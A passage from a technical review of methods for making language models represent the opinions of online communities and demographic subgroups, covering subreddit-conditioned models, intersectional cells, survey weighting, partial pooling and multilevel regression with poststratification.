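| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Finance | 11 | 56.7% | 52.2% |

A score of 50% would mean the name made no difference. The right name helped in every domain, most consistently in politics. In finance, the right name did barely better than a wrong one, so users of most finance forums may want similar answers. The history figure is hard to interpret, because a random draw from five subreddits will sometimes pick the right one unless the researchers excluded it.

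These effects are modest. In another experiment, which may explain why, the researchers trained a model to predict which of two comments had more upvotes, with and without the subreddit's name. The name raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% in politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% in science. Most of what the model could learn about popular comments was the same across subreddits, much as Cao and colleagues found for survey answers.

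Human judges preferred the model with names by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. The judges resembled the forums' members, such as women on Reddit for r/AskWomen, but only 58% used the forum at least occasionally. The others browsed it for five to ten minutes before judging, so part of this result reflects outsiders' impressions of the community.

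The votes reflect style as well as opinion. Users of r/AskHistorians expect long answers with academic sources, while r/History takes similar questions without requiring either. A model can win votes in both by learning how to write for each, without learning any difference in belief, which matters much more than style for a pool that answers contested questions.

The name helped less when the question itself revealed which subreddit it came from. This is encouraging for such a pool, because a question the system puts to every community, such as one about assisted dying, contains no such clue. The name should help most with questions of this kind.

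### Similar language, different members

Noble and Bernardy had earlier tested how much language differs between communities. They trained small models to predict the next word in messages from 510 subreddits, each with at least 5,000 messages in every month of 2015. The best model also learned 16 numbers for each community, which improved prediction by about 4% by the researchers' measure. The improvement was largest for narrow groups, such as fans of one video game or sports team, and smallest for general forums like r/advice.

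The researchers then compared these lists with others based only on which users posted in which subreddits. The two sets of lists were strongly correlated overall, so forums with similar members tend to use similar language. The exceptions show the risk of merging communities because their texts look similar. The language of r/Catholicism resembles that of r/exmormon, a forum for people who have left the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Both forums discuss churches, doctrine and family, but few people belong to both, and their members have very different attitudes to religion.

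### Testing thousands of forums

*CommunityBench* (2026) tests whether models can represent much smaller forums as well. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, wrote 12,149 test questions about 6,919 subreddits. That is fewer than two per community, so the benchmark says more about forums in general than about any one of them. A model receives a profile of the community, a post and usually about four comments, and has four tasks:

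- pick the comment that the community prefers
- predict how its preferences divide among the comments
- write a reply in the community's style
- identify the community from the distribution of its preferences

Lin and Wei tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at picking the preferred comment out of four, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Predicting the distribution was harder. Grok-4 did best at naming the most popular option, with 35% accuracy, but its ranking of the comments was only weakly related to the real one.

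A low distance score can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence of all 17 models, so by that measure it matched distributions best, but it identified the most popular comment less than 10% of the time. This is probably because it spread its probability almost evenly. An even spread is never very far from a divided community's preferences, but it doesn't show what the community prefers.

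On the last task, GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time, and it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the distribution and left only the text. The model mostly recognised what a forum talks about, so its accuracy doesn't show builders that it knows what the forum's members think.

Accuracy was also lower for forums with fewer subscribers. Real conversations helped more than a short description did, so a builder with access to a small forum's posts can do better than with its name alone. A model trained on the benchmark's communities also predicted individuals' survey answers better than one prompted with demographic attributes, which is some evidence that the preferences people learn in forums carry over to their opinions elsewhere.

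The distributions are estimates. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. Lin and Wei inferred the missing counts from the share of upvotes on the whole post, then divided the estimated upvotes among the options. The result measures shares of votes rather than shares of people, so if 100 members upvote both of two comments, the distribution is 50–50 even though all 100 like both.

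### Communities that write their own principles

In all these systems a researcher decides who belongs to a community and what its words mean. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, lets groups do this themselves. CIP's *Community Models* explains how members propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The software sorts the voters into opinion groups by how they voted, and keeps only the principles with high support in every group. The finished model answers a question by drafting a response, checking it against the principles and revising it.

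The principles can contain knowledge that outsiders would probably miss. Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison sentences, wanted its model to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. Therapists employed by a parole department can pass on what clients tell them, so the usual advice to talk to a therapist could put these users at risk. A survey of former prisoners' opinions would be unlikely to cover this risk, and a model prompted with the group's label might well give the usual advice.

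Self-definition also lets almost anything count as a community. CIP's *Community Model Library* includes models for Sri Lankan journalists, a Moroccan business network and a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as well as one based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog. These models are reasonable assistants for the people who made them, but they could not form a pool that represents a population, because they are unrelated to one another.

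The voting rule also creates a difficulty for pluralism, because it protects minorities inside the community by removing any principle that divides them from the majority. Suppose a group of Catholics wrote principles this way and split into two opinion groups, regular Mass-goers and everyone else. Neither group's position on abortion law would pass the vote. The remaining principles might then give the model no guidance on a question that strongly divides Catholics. The method suits a shared assistant much better than a model meant to show the range of a community's views.

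All three pilot communities that CIP describes finished their principles, but their members then rarely used the models. CIP says this is because people can prompt an ordinary chatbot to get what they personally need. It now recommends the process for institutions such as schools, hospitals and courts, where one system serves everyone and individuals can't change it.

### The case for communities that people choose

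People who join a forum share an interest, which people of the same age or nationality may not. They also develop norms together and enforce them through votes and moderation. Their discussions give a model builder a large body of text in which members answer one another's questions and explain their positions. If the aim is steerable pluralism and a user asks how a particular subculture sees something, that subculture's forum is probably the best source available.

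But a forum's text overrepresents the people who write most of it. Stefan Wojcik and Adam Hughes of the Pew Research Center found in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets. Suppose a forum of 1,000 members has the same imbalance, and that 70% of the 100 most active members oppose assisted dying but only 30% of the other 900 do.

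| | Oppose assisted dying |
|---|---|
| Members | 34% |
| Posts, if each reflects its writer's view | 62% |

Of the members, (70 + 270) / 1,000 = 34% are opposed, but 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of posts express opposition. A model trained on every post would present opposition as the majority view in a community where about two thirds of members disagree with it.

A builder can reduce this bias by taking the same number of posts from each author, although this still leaves out members who only read. Sampling this way requires knowing who wrote each post, and Kumar and colleagues removed usernames from their data, which protects privacy but makes the correction impossible. They limited each thread to five training pairs so that a single popular argument cannot dominate, but the same person can still appear in hundreds of threads.

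Votes are better than posts in this respect because readers can vote without writing, but votes are also biased. People who visit a subreddit without belonging to it can usually vote there, and members who expect downvotes may keep unpopular opinions to themselves or leave. Lin and Wei built their community profiles from each forum's 50 most upvoted posts, which works well for finding what a community celebrates but poorly for finding its dissenters. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that adding up votes also assumes everyone in a community has the same preferences. Their model has one target per forum, so it too gives each community a single opinion profile.

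Self-selection is harder to correct than uneven posting. A forum draws people who use the site, write its language and enjoy arguing with strangers. Haller and colleagues met this problem with their model of women. For a religion, a builder can measure the bias by comparing the forum's answers with a survey of the whole group. There is usually no such survey of gamers or people who have left a church, so the builder has little besides the forum's own text to check the model against.

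Without such a survey, there are also no good population weights. Subscriber counts include abandoned accounts, and someone who follows thirty subreddits is counted thirty times. This does little harm in an Overton answer, which includes views without weighting them, and a forum may contribute an argument that would not come from any party or national model. For a distributional answer, a builder who wants to use subcultures has to ask a representative sample of people which ones they belong to.

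## Combining attributes into intersectional cells

Censuses count people by age, sex, education and often religion, so a builder who needs population weights can combine these attributes into cells, such as Catholic women over 65. Cells can capture differences that a single attribute does not, such as the gap between churchgoing white Catholics and white Catholics as a whole. But the number of cells grows quickly. Two age bands, two genders, three levels of education and eleven religions already make 132 cells.

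### From a question to a set of cells

Demographic Pluralism, a system by Wu and colleagues, builds a new set of cells for each question and country. It needs no training on opinion data. In one example, Belgians are asked whether Germany has too much, too little, or about the right amount of influence in the European Union.

The first step is to choose attributes. Age and gender are always included, and a language model reads the question and adds whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant. For this question, it added education and religion. Earlier work cited in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for choosing attributes this way. In that work, more attributes made simulated answers more realistic, while age, gender, race and political ideology alone did much worse.

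The system then lists every combination of values and multiplies their population shares to get a weight for each cell:

$$\bar{w} = P(\text{age and gender}) \times P(\text{education}) \times P(\text{religion})$$

The shares for age and gender come from a joint table. The other shares come from separate statistics, because few countries publish comparable data on how the other attributes overlap.

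The system then removes cells with a weight of zero, along with any remaining combinations that a language model judges unlikely to exist in that country. It rescales the weights of the cells that are left so that they sum to one. Across all questions and countries, the two filters reduce the number of cells from 2.79 million to about 918,000. The median question in a country kept 16 cells, and the largest set had 599.

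The 29 cells kept in the Belgian example include no Muslims with higher education and no Muslims aged 65 or over. Multiplying the shares puts Muslim men under 65 with higher education at about 1% of the population, slightly more than the Muslim men with upper secondary education whom the filter kept. The filter reduces Muslims' combined weight by more than half, from about 5.9% to 2.5%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can exclude real minority groups.

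For each cell, a model next writes a short biography and one to three opinions that person might hold. For Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education, it invented Pieter, a software engineer in Brussels who attends church regularly. In one perspective, Pieter thinks Germany dominates decisions and neglects small countries, while in the other he thinks Germany's influence is about right. Each question gets an average of 88 perspectives per country.

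Finally, the answering model takes the survey question once for each perspective, with the biography and the opinion in its prompt. The system records the probability of each option and averages twice:

$$P(o) = \sum_i w_i \left(\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} P_{ij}(o)\right)$$

Here $P_{ij}(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ for perspective $j$ in cell $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of perspectives in that cell. The inner average keeps a cell with three perspectives from counting more than a cell with one.

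### When shares do not multiply

Multiplying each attribute's share of the population gives the right size for a cell only if the attributes are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults are Black and 300 are Republicans. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.3 gives 3%, or 30 Black Republicans. In the US surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) analysed in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Black Republicans were only about 14% as common as this method predicts, which would mean about 4 people in this example.

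| | Predicted by multiplying | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Black Republicans | 30 | 4 |
| Black, not Republican | 70 | 96 |
| Republican, not Black | 270 | 296 |
| Neither | 630 | 604 |

Black Republicans get about seven times their real weight. Both columns contain 100 Black adults and 300 Republicans, so a builder who checked only those totals against official figures would find nothing wrong.

Wu and colleagues do not use party, but their attributes are correlated too. Religion often follows ethnicity, and older people have usually had less schooling. The education figures describe people aged 25 to 64, but the system also applies them to pensioners. The filter can't correct the resulting errors in cell size, because it can delete a cell but can't shrink a rare one. Wu and colleagues state that their weights do not recover true cell sizes.

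### Finer cells or more perspectives

Wu and colleagues compared the system with *Modular Pluralism* on GlobalOpinionQA and on the health and environment questions in *VITAL*, using four answering models. It reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance in all eight comparisons, by 8.4% to 26.4%. (They use natural logarithms, so the largest possible distance is about 0.83.)

The comparison favours the new system somewhat. The *Modular Pluralism* pool was its six default news and Reddit models, an odd choice for predicting opinion in 131 countries. Asked whether Pakistanis would put the environment ahead of economic growth, one of the six replied that it was an AI language model without a country of origin. The size of the gain also depends on the test. On a random 57% of the GlobalOpinionQA questions, which Wu and colleagues used for a separate comparison, *Modular Pluralism* scored noticeably better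 and the reduction was only 4% to 14%. It is unclear why the results differ.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows distances on all of GlobalOpinionQA, with all cells weighted equally in versions that have them.

| | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Modular Pluralism* | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
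| Full system | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Several perspectives, no cells | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Cells with one perspective each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Same attributes for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

Cells with a single perspective each did worse than *Modular Pluralism* on three of the four models, even though there were usually many more cells than community models. Several perspectives without cells did better than *Modular Pluralism* on all four, but the advantage is small or absent if the fairer comparison is with *Modular Pluralism*'s better scores from the smaller test. Combining cells with several perspectives did best on all four models. Finer division therefore seems to help only when each cell can include differing perspectives.

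In the Pakistani example, the system combined two age bands and two genders into four cells, all Muslim, and wrote 11 perspectives. The probability of agreeing that the environment should come first ranged from 13% to 91% across perspectives, but only from 43% to 75% across cells. The final average was 60%, the same as in the real survey, while *Modular Pluralism* gave 74%. Most of the variation came from opposing opinions that the system had written for the same person. For instance, a 65-year-old woman called Umm Zainab got two perspectives that favour the environment and one that favours it only if the economy does not suffer.

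The cells still contributed something, since removing them raised the distance by 0.015 to 0.045. They may supply accurate information about groups, or they may only make the prompts more varied, in which case 30 arbitrary biographies might work as well. Cao and colleagues tested for the second possibility with random country names, and Orlikowski and colleagues with random groups, but none of these experiments ran the system with the wrong cells.

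When Wu and colleagues replaced the seven-billion-parameter model that writes the biographies and opinions with a 32-billion-parameter one, the text became richer and more varied, but the distance worsened from 0.268 to 0.279. The system also does not need all its perspectives. With only the five that have the largest population weights, it already beat *Modular Pluralism* in most cases, and results levelled off at 20 to 30 perspectives.

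On the health and environment questions, by contrast, using the same five attributes for every question increased the distance most, from 0.239 to 0.350 for Qwen3-14B. Mistral-7B did best with one perspective per cell. These results suggest that no single component matters most for every subject and model. Both sets of questions come from the same surveys, a limitation that Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

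### Whether each cell matches its members

Errors in individual cells can cancel out in a national total, so Wu and colleagues also compared the predictions for cells with the answers of matching individual respondents in the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey. They found matches for 79% of cells. The average distance between predicted and real answers fell from 0.381 with one perspective per cell to 0.267 with several. The national distance fell by a similar proportion, from 0.314 to 0.211, so the improvement did not come only from errors cancelling out.

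This is good evidence that using several perspectives brings predictions closer to the views of people in the cells, but weaker evidence that the system captures differences between cells. Most disagreement lies within groups, so predicting the same accurate national distribution for every cell might also score well.

Another experiment shows that such a copy can be more accurate than a language model. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared Mistral-7B's predictions with real Americans' answers in 169 cells, each combining two attributes. For cells of age and party, the model's average error was 0.300 on a measure similar to the earth mover's distance. Predicting the average of the other cells' real answers to the same question gave an error of 0.133. That method uses survey data the model did not have, but it needs no knowledge of the group.

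Better overall results also don't mean that every group benefits. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that adding demographic details to a prompt can shift errors from some groups to others while overall agreement looks stable. An average over hundreds of thousands of cells could hide such a shift.

### Three ways to weight the cells

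Wu and colleagues tried weighting cells by their estimated population share $w_i$, weighting them equally, and an inverse rule that makes each cell's weight proportional to $1 - w_i$. Equal weighting did best overall, but it never beat population weighting by more than 0.008. The inverse rule gave almost the same results as equal weighting because the two assign nearly the same weights. With 29 Belgian cells, equal weighting gives each one 3.4%, while the inverse rule gives the largest cell 3.2% and the smallest 3.6%.

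Equal weights do not match the makeup of the Belgian population. People aged 65 and over fill 13 of the 29 cells, so they get 45% of the influence instead of about 24%. One cell with 0.015% of the population counts as much as another with 11%. A group also gains influence whenever the system splits it into more cells, as in the earlier example with two Republican models.

Wu and colleagues found that cells with larger population shares tended to have larger errors. Equal weighting reduces the influence of these cells, so it scores slightly better. The relationship is weak, though, with a rank correlation between a cell's weight and its error of at most 0.14, and close to zero for rich countries on GlobalOpinionQA. They also measured each cell's error against the whole country's answers rather than the cell's own, so a cell that correctly differed from the national average would count as wrong.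 They say that equal weighting is not a universal rule. A difference this small is no reason to abandon population shares when estimating national opinion.

### Identities that add and identities that interact

Two reasons could justify a separate model for Black Republican women. The first is that their views may differ from those of Black people, Republicans and women taken separately. The second is that the combination may affect their views beyond what the three attributes contribute separately. People often call both "intersectional", but only the second involves a statistical interaction.

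The term "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote in 1989 that the discrimination Black women face is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) takes "sum" literally. It adds the separate effects of a cell's attributes to make a prediction for that cell, and calls the cell intersectional only if it departs from the prediction. The paper presents this as a working statistical definition, not a replacement for Crenshaw's theory, which is about people's experience and the institutions that shape it.

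Their example is a model that rates the anxiety and depression of imaginary people. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. She is therefore further from the Hindu man than either of the others, even though the effects of gender and religion do not interact.

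Many audits would report this cell as intersectional bias because it is more extreme than each attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues tested this usual criterion on 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and 738 cells each, and it wrongly flagged an average of 66 cells per dataset. Their own test, which compares each cell with the additive prediction, flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset. When they applied both to 13 open models answering questions about imaginary Indians, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of cells and their test flagged 3.0%, with little overlap. The largest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation.

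Running this test on survey data raises two complications. If two attributes nearly always occur together, few people have only one of them, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Rahul and colleagues avoided this by assigning most attributes independently, but attributes in real populations are not independent. Whether effects add also depends on the scale. Suppose 20% of a population supports a policy, and each of two attributes raises support to 40%. If 60% of people with both attributes support it, the effects add in percentage points. In ratios, each attribute doubles support, so the expected figure would be 80%, and 60% would count as an interaction.

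### How opinions combine in real cells

Rahul and colleagues studied models' judgments of imaginary people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked the equivalent question about real opinions, using 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 2,524 to 10,221 respondents. They grouped respondents by one, two or three attributes from age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education, then calculated the answers of every cell with at least 20 people.

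One way to predict the answers of an intersectional cell is to add the shifts of its attributes. A group's shift is its distribution of answers minus the population's. In one survey, 34% of Americans worried a lot about paying bills, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people earning $100,000 or more, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%, a shift of −22, +3 and +19 percentage points. If a second attribute had a shift of +8, −2 and −6 (invented figures), the combined shift would be −14, +1 and +13. Adding this to the population's figures gives a prediction of 20%, 41% and 39% for high earners with that attribute.

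Real pairs came very close to this rule. They contained a median of 0.95 of each single-attribute shift, where 1 of each would be exact addition. The size of the combined shifts also matched the rule, with no sign of an extra effect on average.

Cells nevertheless became more distinctive as attributes accumulated. After correction for sampling noise, the squared distance from the population's answers rose from 0.0082 for one attribute to 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. The study reports this as 2.5-fold growth, which is about 1.6-fold in unsquared distance. Adding the attributes' separate effects can produce such growth, since three shifts of equal size in unrelated directions would triple the squared distance, by the same geometry that put the Muslim woman 5 points away.

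A pool of single-attribute models would miss some of this distinctiveness, because ensembles average distributions instead of adding shifts. In the example about bills, the group with the second attribute would answer 42%, 38% and 20%. Averaging its answers with those of the high earners gives 27%, 40.5% and 32.5%, which is only half the combined shift. So it can be worth representing a cell separately even when its attributes do not interact.

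Additivity also makes the errors from multiplied shares less serious. Suppose that, among the 1,000 adults in the earlier table, 60% of those who are neither Black nor Republican support a policy. Being Black adds 10 points and being Republican subtracts 40, so 30% of Black Republicans support it. Total support is 49% with either the actual or the multiplied counts, because both have the right numbers of Black adults and Republicans. If 70% of Black Republicans supported the policy instead, like other Black adults, the true total would be 49.2%, but the multiplied counts would give 50.2%. Additivity no longer helps if a filter changes the single-attribute totals, as it did for Belgian Muslims, or if someone asks about the size of the cell itself.

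The evidence for addition covers only Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions, and only pairs with at least 100 respondents. A typical wave has about thirty Black Republicans, so the test mostly excludes the rarest combinations, where one might most expect the rule to fail. There could also be interactions on particular questions even though the average is close to zero.

### Two identities in the prompt, one in the answer

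Rennard and Xypolopoulos then tested whether identities combine in models' predictions as they do in people's opinions. They gave eight models a description with one, two or three attributes and asked how 1,000 people who fit it would divide among the answers to each question. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the eight, on only two of the 15 waves.

The test uses the pattern of each model's errors to infer which labels the model used. A model misjudges Black respondents in one characteristic way and Republicans in another. Its error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of those two errors if it used both labels, or just one of them if it used only that label. The following errors, in percentage points on a question with three options, are invented.

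| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Similarity to the error for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for label A | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Error for label B | 0 | +8 | −8 | −0.41 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | −2 | −8 | 0.73 |
| Error for both labels together | +9 | −8 | −1 | |

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two sets of errors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In this example, the errors from the combined prompt are most similar to those from label A alone, as though label B had not been in the prompt. In the real data, the errors from a single label were a closer match than the sum of the labels' errors in 78.4% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and in 75.3% to 81.2% for the other models.

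Those percentages need calibration because the comparison always uses the better of two single labels, so random noise favours the single-label side, and many contests are very close. The researchers therefore built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's errors and the noise they had measured by running the same prompts several times. In these cases, a single label won 40.3% of the time when both labels contributed and 84.3% of the time when only one did. The observed 78.4% lies 87% of the way from the first figure to the second. When each model is calibrated on its own noise, the results range from 83% to 95%.

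The test can't distinguish a model that ignores one label from a model that gives it very little weight, but a direct comparison of shifts supports the same conclusion. On identical cells, addition fit best in 44.4% of comparisons for real people, where sampling noise would have limited even perfect addition to 49.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, addition fit best in 9.3% of comparisons, and the corresponding limit was 29.7%.

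Adding a third label changed little. The sum of all three errors came out best in only 7.8% to 10% of comparisons, close to the 6.6% expected from a model that drops labels and far from the 67.2% expected from one that adds them. The effect persisted when the researchers had some models answer as one person at a time, read the answer probabilities directly, reversed the order of the labels, or told models to consider both identities. Step-by-step reasoning made it slightly stronger in Claude Haiku 4.5.

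### Which identities disappear

The models kept the attribute with the larger real effect in 53% to 58% of cases, only 3 to 7 points better than chance. They therefore made little use of what would be a sensible shortcut, keeping whichever attribute matters more for the question. The next table compares how often models kept an attribute with how often it had the larger real effect.

| Attribute | Kept more or less often than warranted |
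|---|---|
| Gender | +12.5 points |
| Income | +3.0 points |
| Religion | −5.0 points |
| Race | −9.5 points |

Race and religion had the largest real effects of the seven attributes on average, so the models were dropping the information that mattered most. They dropped race too often even in the survey about racial issues.

The loss falls mainly on minorities. GPT-4o-mini kept the labels Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish 19 to 23 points less often than their real effects warranted, but kept "white" 16 points more often. When race and party conflicted, its answer moved toward party 73% of the time. A model prompted as a Black Republican is therefore likely to give a generic Republican's answer.

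The bias against race in Llama-3.1-8B probably does not come from safety training, even though such training discourages models from generalising about race. The bias was already 10.8 points before the developer trained the model to follow instructions, and that training barely changed it. The researchers could not check this for the closed commercial models.

They also leave open whether a model fails to represent the dropped identity or represents it without using it. Robbani's experiment suggests some of both. Inside Mistral-7B, groups with similar real opinions tended to have similar representations, most clearly for age with party and for education with income, and least clearly for race with religion. Yet the model hardly used these representations when answering. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their total error, or 3.9% in a version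 trained to follow instructions.

### Why both sets of results can be right

Wu and colleagues measured how close predictions come to real answers, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured whether a model uses both identities in its prompt. A system can improve on the first measure without improving on the second, because ignoring one identity currently reduces accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for pairs of identities were off by a total variation distance of 0.238. Predicting the pairs by adding the model's own single-attribute shifts was slightly worse, at 0.247, because those shifts were badly wrong.

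The prompts also differ. Rennard and Xypolopoulos supplied only labels, so the model had to infer what they imply. In Demographic Pluralism, the prompt also contains an opinion. Once it states that Pieter thinks Germany has too much influence, the model can choose an answer even if it has learned nothing about educated Christian men in Belgium. This would explain why extra perspectives help so much and why cells with one perspective each do not. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that richer descriptions might combine better than labels, but they did not test them.

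How each study gets a distribution from a model also matters. Wu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer options, which tend to concentrate on one option until several conflicting opinions spread them out. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked for counts out of 1,000, which are already spread out, so extra perspectives would have less to correct. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites an experiment by Meister and colleagues in which models described a distribution of opinion more accurately than they reproduced it by playing roles. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that changing how each simulated person answers reduced the error in every model, separately from any benefit of matching those people to the population.

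Demographic Pluralism's gains therefore probably come more from variety within cells than from accurate knowledge of narrow groups. Shuffling the cells would help settle this. If a Belgian pensioner's biography worked equally well for students, the cells would mainly be supplying varied prompts.

A builder who has survey data on single attributes may represent a cell better by adding the shifts for each attribute than by prompting for the cell. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added the real single-attribute shifts, their predictions for pairs were off by 0.062, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's error. The same respondents appear in both the pair and the single groups, which could have made addition look more accurate than it is, so they also took the shifts from one random half of the sample and tested them on pairs from the other half. The error was 0.106, less than the 0.134 difference between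 two random halves of the same cell, so the shared respondents do not explain the accuracy.

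## Sparse data: how small a group can be measured

Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells by the number of values that attribute can take, so the cells soon outnumber the respondents in any survey. The table adds seven attributes one at a time and divides 10,000 survey respondents evenly among the resulting cells.

| Attribute added | Values | Cells so far | Average respondents per cell |
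|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Gender | 2 | 8 | 1,250 |
| Race | 6 | 48 | 208 |
| Income | 5 | 240 | 42 |
| Party | 3 | 720 | 14 |
| Religion | 5 | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| Education | 6 | 21,600 | 0.46 |

With all seven attributes, at least 11,600 of the 21,600 cells have no respondents. The real number is higher because many people share the common combinations. Even the 36,908 respondents in Pew's study of American religion would average fewer than two per cell.

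This "sparse cell problem", as Simmons and Hare (2023) call it in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, is much older than language models. During John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, the company Simulmatics pooled opinion polls and divided American voters into 480 types, one of which was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". A single poll of 1,500 people would have averaged about three respondents per type.

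### What a small sample can show

A cell with some respondents may still have too few to show what its members think. If a share $p$ of a group's $n$ respondents supports a policy, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far a random sample's figure typically lies from the figure for the whole group. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the group's figure. The table assumes 50% support, where the error is largest, and all its figures are in percentage points.

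| Respondents | Standard error | 95% margin | Gap needed to tell two such groups apart | Apparent error of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | ±22 | 31 | 9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±10 | 14 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3 | 4 | 1 |

The last column matters when a builder tests a community model against survey answers. If a cell has only 20 respondents, a model that predicted the group's true opinion exactly would still seem to be off by 9 points on average. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise against reporting a cell's distance without its number of respondents.

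Small samples can also make groups look different when they aren't. If 100 groups all had exactly 50% support and a survey reached 20 people in each, about 12 of the groups would appear to have support of at least 70% or at most 30%. A builder who searches a survey for distinctive groups will find many that stand out only by chance.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces this noise by combining a cell's own figure with the population's figure:

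$$\hat\theta = \frac{n\,\bar y + \kappa\,\mu}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the support among the cell's $n$ respondents and $\mu$ is support in the population. The variance among individuals in a cell is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of true support between cells is $\tau^2$. The ratio $\kappa = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ acts like a number of imaginary respondents, added to the cell, who answer as the population does.

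Suppose support is 50% in the population and 80% among a cell's respondents. If the individual variance is 0.25 and the variance between cells is 0.01, then $\kappa$ is 25. With 20 respondents, the estimate is (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.5) / 45, or about 63%.

| Respondents in the cell | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated support | 50% | 55% | 63% | 74% | 79% |

A variance of 0.01 means that cells typically differ from the average by 10 points. The builder has to estimate this variance from the survey, but sampling error exaggerates it in the raw results. With 20 respondents per cell, sampling error adds about 0.0125, making the raw variance more than twice the real variance between cells.

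Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for a small group that really is unusual. The next table gives the typical error in percentage points for cells with 20 respondents, using the same $\kappa$.

| True support in the cell | Cell's own figure | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 17.1 |

For the cell with 80% support, pooling nearly doubles the error and moves the estimate towards the majority. The group's real difference of 30 points appears as 13 on average. Pooling flattens differences most for small, distinctive groups, which most need a community model of their own.

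Pooling towards a better figure reduces this drawback. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that real subgroups' opinions come close to the sum of their attributes' separate effects, so a builder can pool a cell towards that sum instead of the national average. If the sum predicts 75% support, the estimate for the cell with 20 respondents is 77% instead of 63%. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) pools each age band towards the neighbouring one, since people of similar ages probably have similar opinions. This reduced bias in simulated surveys that reached too few or too many older people.

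### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Survey researchers usually apply partial pooling to many cells at once through multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. It has four steps:

1. Choose attributes that appear both in the survey and in population statistics, and list every cell.
2. Fit a regression that predicts each respondent's answer from their attributes.
3. Use the regression to predict support in every cell, including the empty ones.
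4. Average the cells, weighting each by the number of people in it.

For a yes-or-no question and three attributes, the regression could be

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta + \alpha^{\text{age}}_{i} + \alpha^{\text{religion}}_{i} + \alpha^{\text{party}}_{i}\right), \qquad \alpha^{k} \sim N(0, \sigma_k^2)$$

The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ converts the sum to a probability. Every age band, religion and party has its own $\alpha$, and the spread $\sigma_k$ controls how strongly the regression pools them. If age bands barely differ in the survey, the estimated spread for age is small and the regression keeps all the age effects close to zero.

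The last step is poststratification. If cell $c$ contains $N_c$ people and has predicted support $\theta_c$, support in a larger group of $N$ people is the following sum over the group's cells:

$$\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\theta_c$$

Suppose a region has 30,000 Catholics who rarely attend Mass and 10,000 who attend weekly. If 60% of the infrequent attenders and 40% of the weekly attenders support a policy, weighting the two groups by population gives 55% support, even if the survey reached equal numbers of each and its raw average was 50%.

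The weights can't correct for differences between a cell's respondents and the rest of the cell. Gao and colleagues point out that poststratification assumes the respondents are representative of everyone in their cell. If the Catholics who answer a survey, or post in a forum, hold different views from other Catholics of the same age and church attendance, the estimate will be wrong however large the sample.

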